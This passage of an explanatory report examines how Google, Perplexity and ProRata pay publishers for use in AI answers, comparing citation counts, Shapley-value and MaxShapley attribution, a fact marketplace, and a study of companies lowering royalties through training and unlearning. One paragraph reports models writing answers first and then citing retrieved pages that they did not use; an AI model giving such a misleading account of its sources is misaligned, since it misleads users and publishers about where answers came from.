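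Google hasn't promised publishers in the pilot any share of its income, nor has it announced a price. An executive at one participating publisher told The Information that Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides for itself what the content is worth. Perplexity, ProRata and Search.com, all far smaller than Google, have offered revenue shares.

### Joining through Search Console

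Google chooses which publishers to invite. By mid-September it had approached at least dozens, in fields well beyond news, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The offer appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones.

An invited publisher accepts the programme's terms and adds its payment details in Search Console, the free tool that shows site owners how their pages perform in Google's search. The publisher can leave at any time. Digital Matters' *Google's AI Contribution Pilot* (2026) argues that this way of joining matters more than the early payments, because a site needs no lawyer or negotiation. The owner of the example recipe site probably already has a Search Console account, so she could join in a few minutes if Google invited her.

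She would then see a panel showing the programme's name, her earnings for the month and some history. She might receive less than the panel shows, because of tax or a minimum payment. AdSense, Google's advertising programme for websites, pays American publishers only once they have earned $100. If the pilot had the same minimum, a site that earned $2 a month would wait more than four years for its first payment.

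### Which pages earn money

In Google's pilot, a page earns money when it "contributes significantly" to the creation of an answer, according to the help document reproduced in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026). The page has to influence the text as the model generates it. Google pays nothing for pages that it uses only to confirm facts or that it links to after the answer is written.

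Take the cook who asks whether she can freeze lentil soup. Suppose the model reads three pages about it:

- The example site's page supplies the warning that red lentils go mushy, and the model builds half of its answer around that.
- A government food-safety page confirms the storage time after the model has written it.
- A famous cooking site appears as a link under the finished answer.

Only the example site should earn anything, under the third trigger in the earlier table, where a page shapes the answer. The famous site is cited and may get a few visits as a result, but it receives no fee. Rijo points out that describing the pilot as payment for citations doesn't fit Google's wording.

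Under this rule, Google wouldn't save money by removing a link, as it could with payment per citation, because the fee doesn't depend on the link. It could still save money by deciding that fewer pages contributed "significantly", a word the help document doesn't define.

A publisher can't see which of the three things happened to its page. Erickson, in *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, describes the pilot as a partnership with websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI answers. The help document rules out payment for checking facts, though a food blogger could reasonably read Erickson's description as promising it. Both descriptions can be accurate if Google pays for a fact that the model takes from a page as it writes, but not for a second page that confirms it.

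The recipe site's owner couldn't tell from Search Console's other figures how close her pages came to passing Google's test. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report that counts impressions, the number of times a site appeared in Google's AI features. But a link added after the answer was written can count as an impression, so the site could have thousands of impressions and no earnings.

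### What the publishers received

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes the passages in which The Information gives the payouts. They describe different publishers:

| Participant | Reported earnings | Importance to the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year | A bigger part of its revenue than for the next publisher |
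| One that joined a few months before the report | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | Not much of its business |
| Smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months | Not reported |
| Several small to midsize blogs and websites | No dollar figure | Less than a tenth of 1% of advertising revenue |

The last two rows may overlap, and some summaries have merged the other rows as well. Schwartz's article attributes both a $1 million deal and earnings of less than $1,000 to a single publisher, and in a video he gave 0.1% of advertising revenue as the average for all 100 participants. Rijo shows that this percentage can't be right for the top earner, because the publisher would need $1 billion a year in advertising revenue for $1 million to be 0.1% of it.

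A tenth of 1% of the recipe site's $2,000 monthly advertising income is $2, the same as it earns from 100 visits. In the earlier example, falling search traffic cost the site between $300 and $960 a month, so the payment would replace less than 1% of even the smaller loss.

The dollar figure is less discouraging. Less than $1,000 over, say, four months could mean up to $250 a month, an eighth of the recipe site's income. But The Information doesn't give the size of the sites in that group, and a site with $100,000 a month in advertising revenue could also have earned less than $1,000, which would hardly matter to it. The reports show that several sites in the pilot, some of them small, earned almost nothing compared with their advertising revenue, but they can't show that a one-person site gets only $2.

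All of this comes from a few unnamed people, and disappointed publishers may be more willing to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. Still, the publisher that earned $50,000 to $60,000 was describing its own earnings, and the reports of low payments agree with what two executives told Digiday two weeks earlier. One called the money "peanuts" compared with advertising, and the other said the "lowball numbers" didn't make joining worthwhile.

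A site's earnings seem to depend on its subject as well as its size. Rijo reports that sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. This is probably because few other pages have the same information. When a game's developer changes the rules, for example, the change isn't in the training data of a model trained months earlier, and perhaps five sites have explained it by the next day. If Google pays for what a page adds, a recipe site with thousands of rivals is in a poor position.

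### "Quite black box"

The participants' main complaint is that they don't know how Google calculates the payments. Davies and Guaglione quote one person who calls the pilot "quite black box". Payments also rise and fall from month to month without a stated reason.

Advertising income varies too, but a publisher can usually find out why by checking whether visits or the rate per thousand fell. If the owner's payment from the pilot falls from $40 to $20, she sees only the monthly total. She can't tell whether people searched less for soup because spring arrived, Google cut its rate, or a newly invited site has a better page on lentils, and each cause would call for a different response.

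Getting only a monthly total also limits what publishers can learn from taking part. The Information reports that some joined to find out what kind of content is most valuable to Google's AI, so that they could produce more of it. To learn anything from the total, the recipe site's owner would have to change one thing at a time and wait, and Google might change its formula in the meantime. In Cloudflare's scheme, the search company Ceramic.ai at least lists the queries and passages involved.

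Schwartz thinks Google should be more open about how it pays. Google has some reason to keep the formula secret. If it announced that a page earned money for, say, stating a number no other page had, publishers would soon fill their pages with unusual numbers. But it could tell each participant which pages had earned money, and how often, without explaining how it judged them.

Critics quoted by Digiday call the programme a "legal fig leaf". They presumably suspect that small payments let Google tell courts and regulators that it compensates publishers, while it keeps control of the amount. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reported that Google had earlier told British lawmakers it was willing to pay for access to content but not for training, and would not define AI Overviews as a use of journalism that called for payment. Google now pays some websites for contributing to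 AI Overviews, though under a programme that it can change or end.

Google replies that this is an early-stage pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content, and that the payments come on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. The first point is fair, because a company testing a new formula on 100 sites will get some amounts wrong, and the 2026 rates are weak evidence of what Google might pay in 2028. The second is harder for publishers to accept, because AI Overviews reduce the traffic that the payments are supposed to supplement.

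Several larger publishers have refused to join in the hope of a better offer. They have some reason to wait, since Rijo, citing the Prebid guide, reports that direct deals with AI companies can be worth up to $50 million a year. Even they have limited power over Google, which uses one crawler for both search and AI answers. A recipe blogger has almost none, and turning down the pilot doesn't by itself keep her pages out of AI answers, because a separate setting controls that. If she has no objection to the terms, she is better off accepting the $2.

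Google also pays news publishers through programmes separate from the pilot. Erickson says it pays more than 5,500 European publications for showing their content in search, including in the AI features, and more than 2,800 partners through Google News Showcase. It also has a News AI pilot with over 200 publications, which buys extra rights and special ways of delivering content. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported in October that the News AI pilot was growing. A small local newspaper might qualify for one of these programmes, but a recipe site wouldn't.

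### Perplexity's two programmes

The AI search company Perplexity started sharing revenue with publishers in 2024. Its first partners included *Time*, *Der Spiegel*, *Fortune*, *The Texas Tribune* and Automattic, whose WordPress.com hosts many small blogs. When Perplexity used a partner's content in an answer and sold an advertisement beside it, the partner was to receive a share of the advertising revenue, which Perplexity described only as a double-digit percentage.

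The total amount Perplexity pays publishers is unknown. Jessica Chan, the company's head of publisher partnerships, declined to give it in Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, citing the publishers' privacy. In the same interview, she criticized platforms such as Apple News, where she thinks publishers have "little visibility into how revenue is actually split".

Perplexity has since stopped selling advertisements because it worried they would reduce users' trust in its answers, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Publishers whose contracts give them a share of its advertising revenue now receive nothing from that share, unless Perplexity has replaced the money from another source.

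The second programme, Comet Plus, pays publishers from subscription revenue. Perplexity announced it in August 2025 as a $5-a-month addition to Comet, its web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025) reported that publishers would get 80% of the subscription revenue and that Perplexity had set aside an initial $42.5 million. MediaPost, citing the company's announcement, reported that the remaining 20% would cover computing costs.

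Perplexity divides the money according to three kinds of traffic. If a subscriber opens the soup recipe in Comet and reads it herself, that counts as a human visit. If she asks a question and Comet's answer cites the recipe, that counts as a search citation. If she tells the assistant to find a soup for six people and order the ingredients, and it uses the recipe to do so, that counts as an agent action. It isn't clear how much a citation counts compared with a visit. Paying for human visits is unusual among AI payment schemes, because the payment adds to what the site already earns from showing those readers advertisements.

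The $42.5 million was Perplexity's own money, put in before subscribers had paid anything. To raise the same amount in a year from 80% of $5 a month, Comet Plus would need

$42,500,000 ÷ (0.80 × $5 × 12) ≈ 885,000 subscribers.

Digiday describes a broader pool, in which Perplexity combines revenue from Comet Plus with revenue from its more expensive subscriptions, Pro and Max. Probably only part of each Pro subscription goes into the pool. If the full $20 a month did, publishers would get $16 and Perplexity would have only $4 left to pay for running its models and the rest of the company.

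Small publishers could ask to join by email, Search Engine Journal reported, but the first partners Perplexity named were large: CNN, Condé Nast, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times*, *Fortune*, *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*. Not all publishers wanted a share. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, was suing the company when Perplexity announced Comet Plus, and a judge had just refused to dismiss the case. There are no public figures for what Comet Plus has paid publishers.

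### Gist and Search.com

ProRata, a company founded by Bill Gross, who pioneered pay-per-click search advertising in the 1990s, built its business around sharing revenue. It promises publishers half of what its AI search engine, Gist, earns. Its software estimates how much of each answer came from each source and divides the publishers' half in those proportions. (Shapley values, from game theory, are another way to make such a division.)

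Suppose Gist earned 2 cents in advertising from an answer about freezing soup, as much as the recipe site earns from a visit. Publishers would get 1 cent. If the software attributed 30% of the answer to the recipe site, the site would receive 0.3 cents and would need about seven such answers to make up for one lost visit. That rate is good compared with most schemes so far, but a small site would struggle to earn 2,000 dollars a month from it, because that would take about 670,000 such answers from a search engine that few people use.

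ProRata seems to have recognised this. In September 2025 it launched Gist Answers, a box that publishers put on their own pages where readers can ask questions. By then it had agreements with about 750 publications. The box brings ProRata the readers it lacks and keeps them on the publisher's site. But like micropayments, it can earn money only from people who still visit the site, which is a weakness for a recipe blogger whose visitors have stopped coming from Google.

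Search.com, another AI search engine, also offers publishers a share of its advertising income. Too little is known about its revenue, formula or payouts to estimate what a site might earn.

| Scheme | Source of the money | Publishers' share | How the company divides it | Known payouts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's first programme | Advertising beside answers | Double-digit percentage | By use in answers that carry advertisements | None | Perplexity has dropped advertising |
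| Comet Plus | Subscriptions, after a starting pool of $42.5 million | 80% | By visits, citations and agent actions | None | Announced in August 2025 |
| Gist | ProRata's revenue from answers | 50% | By estimated contribution to each answer | None | Extended to publishers' own sites in September 2025 |

### A large share of a small income

The percentages in the table are high. Google's pilot has no stated percentage at all, yet it is the only one of these programmes known to have paid a publisher more than $1 million a year. A publisher's income from a revenue share is

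product's income × publishers' share × this publisher's part of the pool,

and the first number varies far more than the second. A share can't go above 100%, while one AI product may earn thousands of times as much as another.

Suppose a new AI search product earns all its income from 40,000 subscribers who each pay $5 a month, and 80% of that income goes to 2,000 publishers. Suppose also that a large product earns $100 million a month, but only 2% goes to the same number of publishers. The figures are invented, and the comparison assumes for now that each publisher gets an equal share.

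| | Small product | Large product |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $200,000 | $100 million |
| Publishers' share | 80% | 2% |
| Monthly pool | $160,000 | $2 million |
| Payment to each of 2,000 publishers | $80 | $1,000 |

The recipe site would get 4% of its old advertising income from the generous company and half of it from the stingy one.

Assuming an equal split also overstates what a small site would earn, because real schemes divide the pool by use. Suppose the 100 largest publishers account for three-quarters of the counted visits, citations and other uses. That leaves $40,000 of the small product's pool for the other 1,900, or about $21 each. For those 1,900 to average $2,000 a month, the product would need revenue of $19 million a month, which would take 3.8 million subscribers instead of 40,000.

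Signing up more publishers makes each payment smaller unless it also attracts subscribers. If the product accepted another 1,900 small sites that were used as often as the first 1,900, and the large publishers kept their three-quarters, each small site's payment would fall from $21 to about $10.50. Small sites need an open scheme to get in at all, but that openness also reduces what each of them receives.

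A revenue share has one advantage over a fixed fee. If the small product's income grew tenfold while the publishers and their shares of the pool stayed the same, $21 would become $210 without anyone having to negotiate. Publishers that join early are partly betting on the company's growth, like an employee who accepts stock in place of some salary. A recipe blogger risks little on that bet if joining takes her an hour, but she can't pay this month's hosting bill with future growth.

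Google's payments to several small sites reportedly came to less than 0.1% of the sites' own advertising revenue. If Google shared 0.1% of its search revenue, which was about $198 billion in 2024, the pool would be about $198 million a year, more than four times Perplexity's starting pool. Split equally, it would pay 2,000 publishers $99,000 each, or a million websites $198 each, which is $16.50 a month.

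## How can the value of one answer be divided among its sources?

The simplest way to divide the money an AI company sets aside for an answer is to count citations. If an answer links to three pages, each publisher gets a third. The shares are easy to calculate, and anyone can check them by looking at the links. But the links don't reliably show which pages the system used.

### Pages read and pages credited

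In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) used logs from AI search systems to check how many of the relevant pages each system opened were cited in its answers. They studied about 14,000 answers to real users' questions from March and April 2025.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages read per answer (median) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
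| Pages credited per answer (median) | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no page visit in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |

Perplexity's system typically credited half of the pages it read, and Gemini credited none. GPT-4o seemed to credit every page, but Strauss and colleagues doubt that it did. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log of what it had read, so OpenAI had probably trimmed the log to little more than the pages GPT-4o cited. The researchers may also have overstated how much the other two systems left uncredited, because they assumed that every page in a log was relevant to the answer.

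These systems have changed a good deal since then. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about American home internet service to newer models from the same three companies every day from late June to September 2026. Gemini cited about ten pages per answer, the model behind ChatGPT cited two, and Perplexity's cited nothing in 96% of its answers. When the researchers later sent the questions to ChatGPT's model again, its searches returned 26 pages per question on average, and it cited three.

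Other studies get very different counts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), ChatGPT averaged 14.7 sources per answer, more than Copilot, Perplexity or Gemini. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten models, and only 7.2% had no citation. The counts differ partly because researchers often use the interface for programmers, where a model can behave differently from the public product. *Sources of Truth* (2026) found that one of OpenAI's smaller models, used through this interface, cited just 31 websites in an entire audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Chen and Koudas also used a small OpenAI model through this interface, so their figures of 26 pages consulted and three cited may not apply to the public version of ChatGPT.

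A publisher's earnings also depend on what counts as a citation. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) captured 77 responses from Perplexity's Sonar, each listing about 15 sources. Chen and Koudas found almost no citations, probably because they counted only links in the answer itself. A publisher would earn a regular fee from Perplexity if every listed source counted, but next to nothing if only those links did.

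A publisher usually can't tell when an AI system has read its page without crediting it. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, looked for uncredited pages in the data that AI services return. In every response they captured from Perplexity and Gemini, the list of search results was identical to the list of credited sources. Google's AI Overviews came with only one list. The publisher's server log may show a fetch shortly before the answer appeared, but that doesn't prove the page was useful.

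### Why a citation is weak evidence

Chance strongly affects which pages get the links. When Mehri and colleagues sent Google the same query twice on the same day, the second AI Overview repeated only about two thirds of the pages cited in the first. This would even out over millions of answers, but a small site that is relevant to only a few questions could see its fee double one month and halve the next without changing anything.

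The order of the pages also affects which ones a model cites. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model eight pages at a time in varying order. It cited the same page in 60% of answers when the page came first and in 43% when it came last. With a fixed fee per citation, a page would therefore earn about 40% more in first place than in last for identical text. Gemini's model showed no such effect. ChatGPT's model also preferred websites it could name from memory. At the same position in its search results, these had 1.6 times the odds of being cited, which puts a little-known recipe site at a disadvantage.

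A citation can be accurate even when the cited page contributed nothing to the answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can write an answer without using the retrieved pages, then look through them for one that fits and cite it. Other citations don't support the text beside them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which about 11% of 98,020 separate claims lacked enough support.

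*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separately measures how often a system selects a page and how much the page seems to influence the answer. Payment should presumably depend on influence, as it is meant to in Google's pilot.

Even with perfect citations, a simple count would credit every cited page equally, although two pages may say the same thing while a third says something that no other page does.

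### The Shapley value

Suppose an answer about freezing lentil soup is worth 12 cents and contains two facts worth 6 cents each. Sites A and B both report how long the soup keeps. Only site C warns that red lentils go mushy.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the best-known way to divide such a sum. Imagine that the sources arrive one at a time in random order, and that each receives whatever value it adds on arrival. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. For source *i* among *m* sources,

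φᵢ = (1 ÷ m!) × Σ [U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P)].

Here P is the set of sources that arrived before *i*, and U(P) is what the answer would be worth with only those sources. The sum runs over all m! orders (m! is m × (m − 1) × … × 1). Three sources have six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
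| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

A comes before B in half of the orders, so they split the 6 cents for the storage time equally. C gets 6 cents for the warning in every order.

The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties that most people would want from a fair division:

- The payments add up to the full value of the answer.
- Two sources that could replace each other get the same amount.
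- A source that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the value of the answer is the sum of several parts, a source's payment is the sum of its payments for those parts.

The last property allows the value of each fact to be divided separately and the results added up, which is much easier than listing every order.

Other rules divide the same 12 cents differently. The table assumes that A published the storage time before B.

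| Rule | A | B | C | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal payment per citation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Payment to the first to publish | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Payment to indispensable sources only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With equal payment per citation, C loses 2 cents because two other sites gave the same storage time. If a fourth site also gave that time and got a link, C's payment would fall to 3 cents, although its warning would be just as useful.

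The last row uses the leave-one-out method, which pays each source the value the answer would lose without it. If A is removed, B still supplies the storage time, so A gets nothing, and the same goes for B. Yet the answer would lose 6 cents if both were removed. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, point out that leave-one-out payments need not add up to the full value and give overlapping sources too little credit. Here the AI company would keep the remaining 6 cents.

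Using the Shapley value still requires somebody to decide what a partial answer is worth. The first table assumes that half the facts are worth half the money. Suppose instead that the cook has no use for the answer unless it has both facts. In each order, the full 12 cents then goes to the source that completes the set. C does this in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so on average C gets 8 cents and A and B get 2 cents each.

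### MaxShapley

Calculating each source's share exactly requires knowing what the answer would be worth with every possible combination of sources. Six sources have 64 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. For each combination, the AI company would have to generate the answer again from only those pages and have a model grade the result.

The grades are unreliable too. In one test by Patel and colleagues, two answers that meant the same thing to a human reader got 0.3 and 1.0 out of 1. Each answer got the same grade in all ten runs, so the difference came from the wording.

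The MaxShapley method divides an answer's value among its sources without rewriting the answer. A language model first breaks the finished answer into key points, such as the storage time and the warning about red lentils. It then scores how well each page supports each point, from 0 to 1. Each page's share is calculated from these scores by arithmetic.

The arithmetic is fast because MaxShapley assumes that a key point is worth only as much as the support from its best source. Once one page fully supports the storage time, a second page that repeats it adds nothing. For any set of sources S,

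U(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ × (the highest support score for point j among the sources in S),

where wⱼ is the weight of key point j. Each point is now a small separate problem, which a computer can solve exactly by sorting the scores.

Suppose A fully supports the storage time and scores 1.0, while B mentions it vaguely and scores 0.4. If A is counted first, it adds 1.0 and B adds nothing. If B is counted first, it adds 0.4 and A adds the remaining 0.6. On average A adds 0.8 and B adds 0.2, so A gets 4.8 of the 6 cents and B gets 1.2.

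Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three public datasets, with six candidate pages for each question. Two people marked which pages were relevant. The overlap between the marked pages and MaxShapley's highest-scoring pages was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every question had two relevant pages and MaxShapley always found at least one, a score of 0.88 would mean that it found both about four times in five.

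MaxShapley used less than 6% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the exact calculation. The best rival shortcut, KernelSHAP, needed about 15 times as many tokens to do equally well on one dataset. MaxShapley's ranking of the pages agreed strongly with the exact calculation on two datasets but only moderately on the third, MS MARCO, whose pages sometimes confused even people. On a larger set that included questions with more steps, the average overlap was lower but still above 0.7.

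These results are encouraging for identifying useful pages, but they are weaker evidence that the payments would be accurate. The tests compare which pages ranked highest and in what order, so a method could correctly rank C above A and still pay C 5 cents instead of 6. MaxShapley also measures whether a page supports the answer, not whether the model used it, so a page could earn money for a fact the model could have produced without it.

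The rule that a second source adds nothing works better for a soup recipe than for a medical question, where independent confirmation is worth paying for. Patel and colleagues describe a variant that gives some credit for each further source, but it would also pay for copies unless someone removed them first.

Even a cheap calculation costs money for every answer, and the amount to divide may be a cent or less. An AI company could save money by calculating shares for only one answer in 1,000 and multiplying those payments by 1,000. That would work well for a large newspaper, but a recipe site whose pages contributed to 500 answers a month would get nothing in about three months out of five. In the other months, it would be paid for 1,000 answers or more.

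### A marketplace for facts

MaxShapley divides value only among the pages that the system has retrieved. If twenty sites report the storage time and the search returns one of them, that site gets the full 6 cents.

In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) propose a marketplace that would count the other nineteen. The unit of payment is a single fact or piece of commentary, which they call a "lego block". Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which hasn't said how its own marketplace measures value.

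A language model splits each article into blocks as soon as a crawler finds it. Software then merges blocks with the same meaning and records which publishers carried each one and when. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves articles as usual, but the model reads their blocks instead of the full text and cites the blocks it uses. The marketplace can then look up every publisher of those blocks, including any whose articles the search didn't return.

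To compare payment rules, Mobius and colleagues imagine a reader who goes through the publishers one by one and credits each with the facts that are new to her. If she reads them in random order and values every fact equally, the publishers of a fact share its value equally. This gives the Shapley division of 3, 3 and 6 cents, whereas counting citations gives each publisher 4 cents. If she reads them in the order they published, the first to publish a fact gets all of its value. If she values only a complete answer, she arrives at the division of 2, 2 and 8 cents.

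The researchers tried this on news about the war between Iran and the United States. They sampled searches from one hour on 28 June 2026, and 1,974 of these produced an answer that cited at least one block. The articles came from 1,375 publishers. They classed 137 of these publishers as premium, meaning established outlets with large reporting operations.

| | Counting only pages retrieved for the question | Counting the whole index |
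|---|---|---|
| Publishers per cited block (mean) | 1.23 | 22.4 |
| Cited blocks with a single publisher | 86% | 27% |
| Premium publishers' share, equal sharing | 54% | 42% |
| Premium publishers' share, first publication | 53–54% | 46–50% |

The rule for dividing the money hardly matters if the calculation covers only the retrieved pages, because most facts then seem to have a single source. If it covers the whole index, paying the first publisher moves four to eight percentage points of the money to premium outlets. The result is a range because many articles carry only a date, and the researchers tried several ways of filling in the missing publication time.

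For publishers outside the premium group, the difference between the two columns is larger than the difference between the rules. Under equal sharing they get 58% of the money if the whole index counts, and 46% if only the retrieved pages do. But there are far more of them. From a pool of $100,000, equal sharing across the whole index would give the average premium publisher about $306 and the average for all the others about $47. (The others include some large websites, so a one-person site would probably get less.)

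Publishers could inspect such an index to see which facts it credits to them and who else reported the same ones. They would still depend on the AI company's report of how often its answers used each fact. The index also does not determine the size of the pool, which Mobius and colleagues leave open.

The researchers chose a war because many outlets cover the same events at once, so 22 publishers per fact is probably high for other subjects. The software will also make mistakes when it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. When the researchers added errors to as many as one record in five, the gap between the two rules barely changed. But those errors were random, so the test wouldn't reveal whether the software regularly misreads small sites, which would cost those sites money.

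### Breaking a story and repeating one

Suppose a one-person local news site reports that the council will close the swimming pool, and 19 other outlets repeat the story. An AI answer uses this one fact, which is worth 6 cents. The table shows what the site earns, and what it would have earned if it had repeated the story from another outlet.

| Rule | The site broke the story | The site repeated the story |
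|---|---|---|
| Equal payment per citation, with three links | 2 cents if it gets a link, otherwise nothing | 2 cents if it gets a link, otherwise nothing |
| Equal sharing across the whole index | 0.3 cents | 0.3 cents |
| Payment to the first to publish | 6 cents | Nothing |
| Payment to indispensable sources only | Nothing | Nothing |

Equal sharing favors sites that repeat news over those that discover it. The more important a story is, the more outlets copy it and the less its discoverer earns. Mobius and colleagues found that cited news facts had 35 publishers on average, compared with fewer than six for commentary. Equal sharing therefore pays a site more for commenting on a story than for discovering it.

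Paying the first publisher looks much better for a small site with a scoop. The local reporter gets 20 times as much as under equal sharing, even if every reader heard the news from a bigger outlet. But few small sites break stories often. In the Iran data, about 35% of the publishers whose facts appeared in answers would have earned nothing under this rule, while the top 50 publishers' share would have risen from 50% to 69%. All of the premium group's gain would have gone to American outlets, and the share of premium outlets in other countries would have fallen slightly.

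The rule also depends on accurate timestamps. One specialised information site ranked 95th under equal sharing and fourth under first publication. Mobius and colleagues don't believe that it broke those stories, and suspect that its recorded times were too early. When an article had only a date, their crawler recorded it as published at midnight, which puts it ahead of everything else from that day. A dishonest publisher could also backdate its articles. Even with correct times, if two reporters discover the same thing independently, the one who files an hour later gets nothing.

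If only indispensable sources earn money, the local reporter gets 6 cents per answer until somebody copies the story, and nothing after that. This rule gives publishers a reason to write things that are hard to match with anyone else's work, whether or not they are useful. Mobius and colleagues raise the same objection to the version of the Shapley value that pays only for complete answers. An error in matching two sentences could also make an ordinary fact look exclusive and earn its publisher a large payment.

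A compromise could give half of each fact's value to its first publisher and split the other half equally among all twenty outlets, including the first publisher. The local site would then get 3.15 cents if it broke the story and 0.15 cents if it only repeated it.

None of these rules does much for the recipe site. The storage time for cooked lentils was common knowledge long before the web existed, so a first-publication rule would pay whoever has the oldest page in the index. If 1,000 sites gave the same storage time, equal sharing of the 6 cents would pay each of them 0.006 cents. The owner would earn more from information only she has, such as her own test of which lentils are still good after three months in the freezer, but only until another site repeated her result.

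Equal sharing also encourages cheating. A company that runs one of the 20 outlets gets a twentieth of the money. If it copies the story to five more websites that look independent, it gets six of 25 shares, or almost a quarter. Merging copies within one publisher doesn't prevent this, because Mobius and colleagues identify publishers by their web domain, so somebody would have to check who owns each site.

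### How an AI company can lower its own bill

The AI company that pays according to the formula also controls the system the formula measures. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could use this control to pay authors less while its model kept writing like them.

Their experiments concern training, not retrieval. They consider a scheme in which an independent organisation estimates how much each training text influenced an output, then pays the writers in proportion. The two methods they tested, TRAK and LoGra, use gradients, which describe how the model's internal numbers would change if it trained a little more on a text. When a model has already learned a book well, it has little left to learn from it, so the gradient is small and the book tends to get a lower score.

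This gives the company an odd incentive to train more on an author's book, which can make the model better at imitating the author while reducing the author's score. The company can also use a process called unlearning to make the model partly forget books that cost nothing to use. Those books' gradients then grow, and they receive a larger share of the credit.

Keating and colleagues trained a very small model on 20 classic books. In each trial, they treated 15 as books whose authors were owed money and five as free. Before any manipulation, both methods gave the 15 books 72 cents of every dollar.

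| Change to the model | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Correct predictions of the next character in the authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68% |
| Extra training on the authors' books | 65 cents | 67 cents | 61% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of the free books | 47 cents | 61 cents | 58% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48% |

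The researchers also used GPT-4o, a larger model, to identify which of the 20 books each output resembled. It picked the right book 67% of the time before the changes and 82% after the strongest version of them. By this measure, the smaller model imitated the authors better while their pay under TRAK fell by more than 60%.

The result is less alarming in light of the last column, which shows that the model became much worse at predicting the authors' text. A company selling a product might not accept that in return for a smaller royalty bill. Under LoGra, the strongest version saved the company only 12 cents in the dollar. The model had about 11 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of a commercial chatbot's, and nobody yet knows whether the same changes would work as well in a full-size model.

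Tests by Keating and colleagues show that two well-known attribution methods can fail even under favourable conditions. The company in their scenario doesn't know which method the independent organisation uses and can't try it out in advance, alter the authors' texts or submit a different model for inspection. It only makes training choices that every AI company makes anyway, so it could plausibly deny that it meant to cut anyone's pay. The paper doesn't prove mathematically that payment by attribution must fail, and Keating and colleagues say they don't claim this of every such scheme.

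The incentive itself is more general than the experiment. A company that wants to maximise profit cares about

value it gets from the authors' work − payment to the authors.

If the company can lower an author's payment without losing as much value, it has a reason to do so. An attribution method is safe only if the company's choices that reduce an author's score also reduce what it gains from the author's work by at least as much.

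Retrieval offers a similar opportunity, without any retraining. In the 12-cent answer, A and B share 6 cents for the storage time and C gets 6 for the warning. If the AI company publishes its own page with the storage time, three sources now supply that fact, so A and B get 2 cents each and the company keeps 2. If its page also repeats the warning about red lentils, C's payment falls from 6 cents to 3. The company then pays 7 cents instead of 12 for the same answer. Retrieving free pages with the same facts would save it just as much.

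Paying the first publisher would stop this trick, because a late copy would earn nothing. The trick would also fail if the company had to pay outside publishers the full 12 cents, however much credit its own pages or free ones received. A fixed payout would also remove the saving in the experiment with the 20 books, because money taken from one author would have to go to another. The company could still favour some authors over others, and it would have a strong reason to argue for a smaller pool.

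Keating and colleagues leave defences to future work. They recommend testing any proposed payment method assuming the AI company follows all the rules and still tries to keep its costs down.

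## Could a small site live on these payments?

Suppose the example recipe site loses 30% of its 100,000 monthly visits to AI answers. This is between the earlier estimates of 15% and 48% for a site that depends on Google. At 2 cents a visit, the site's income drops from $2,000 to $1,400 a month, so AI payments would have to bring in $600 a month to make up the difference.

Even large publishers may face a loss of that size. The Media Copilot's *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (2026) cites a study by Britain's Association of Online Publishers, in which Google referrals to eight major publishing groups fell by 7.1% in one quarter. Five quarters at that pace would cut their Google referrals by about 30%.

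### Paid fetches needed and actual crawler counts

At Cloudflare's minimum price of a tenth of a cent, the site needs 600,000 paid fetches a month to earn $600. It needs 120,000 at TollBit's sample rate of half a cent, and 60,000 at 1 cent. If the site has 500 recipes, AI companies would have to pay for each one an average of 40 times a day at the lowest price and four times a day at the highest.

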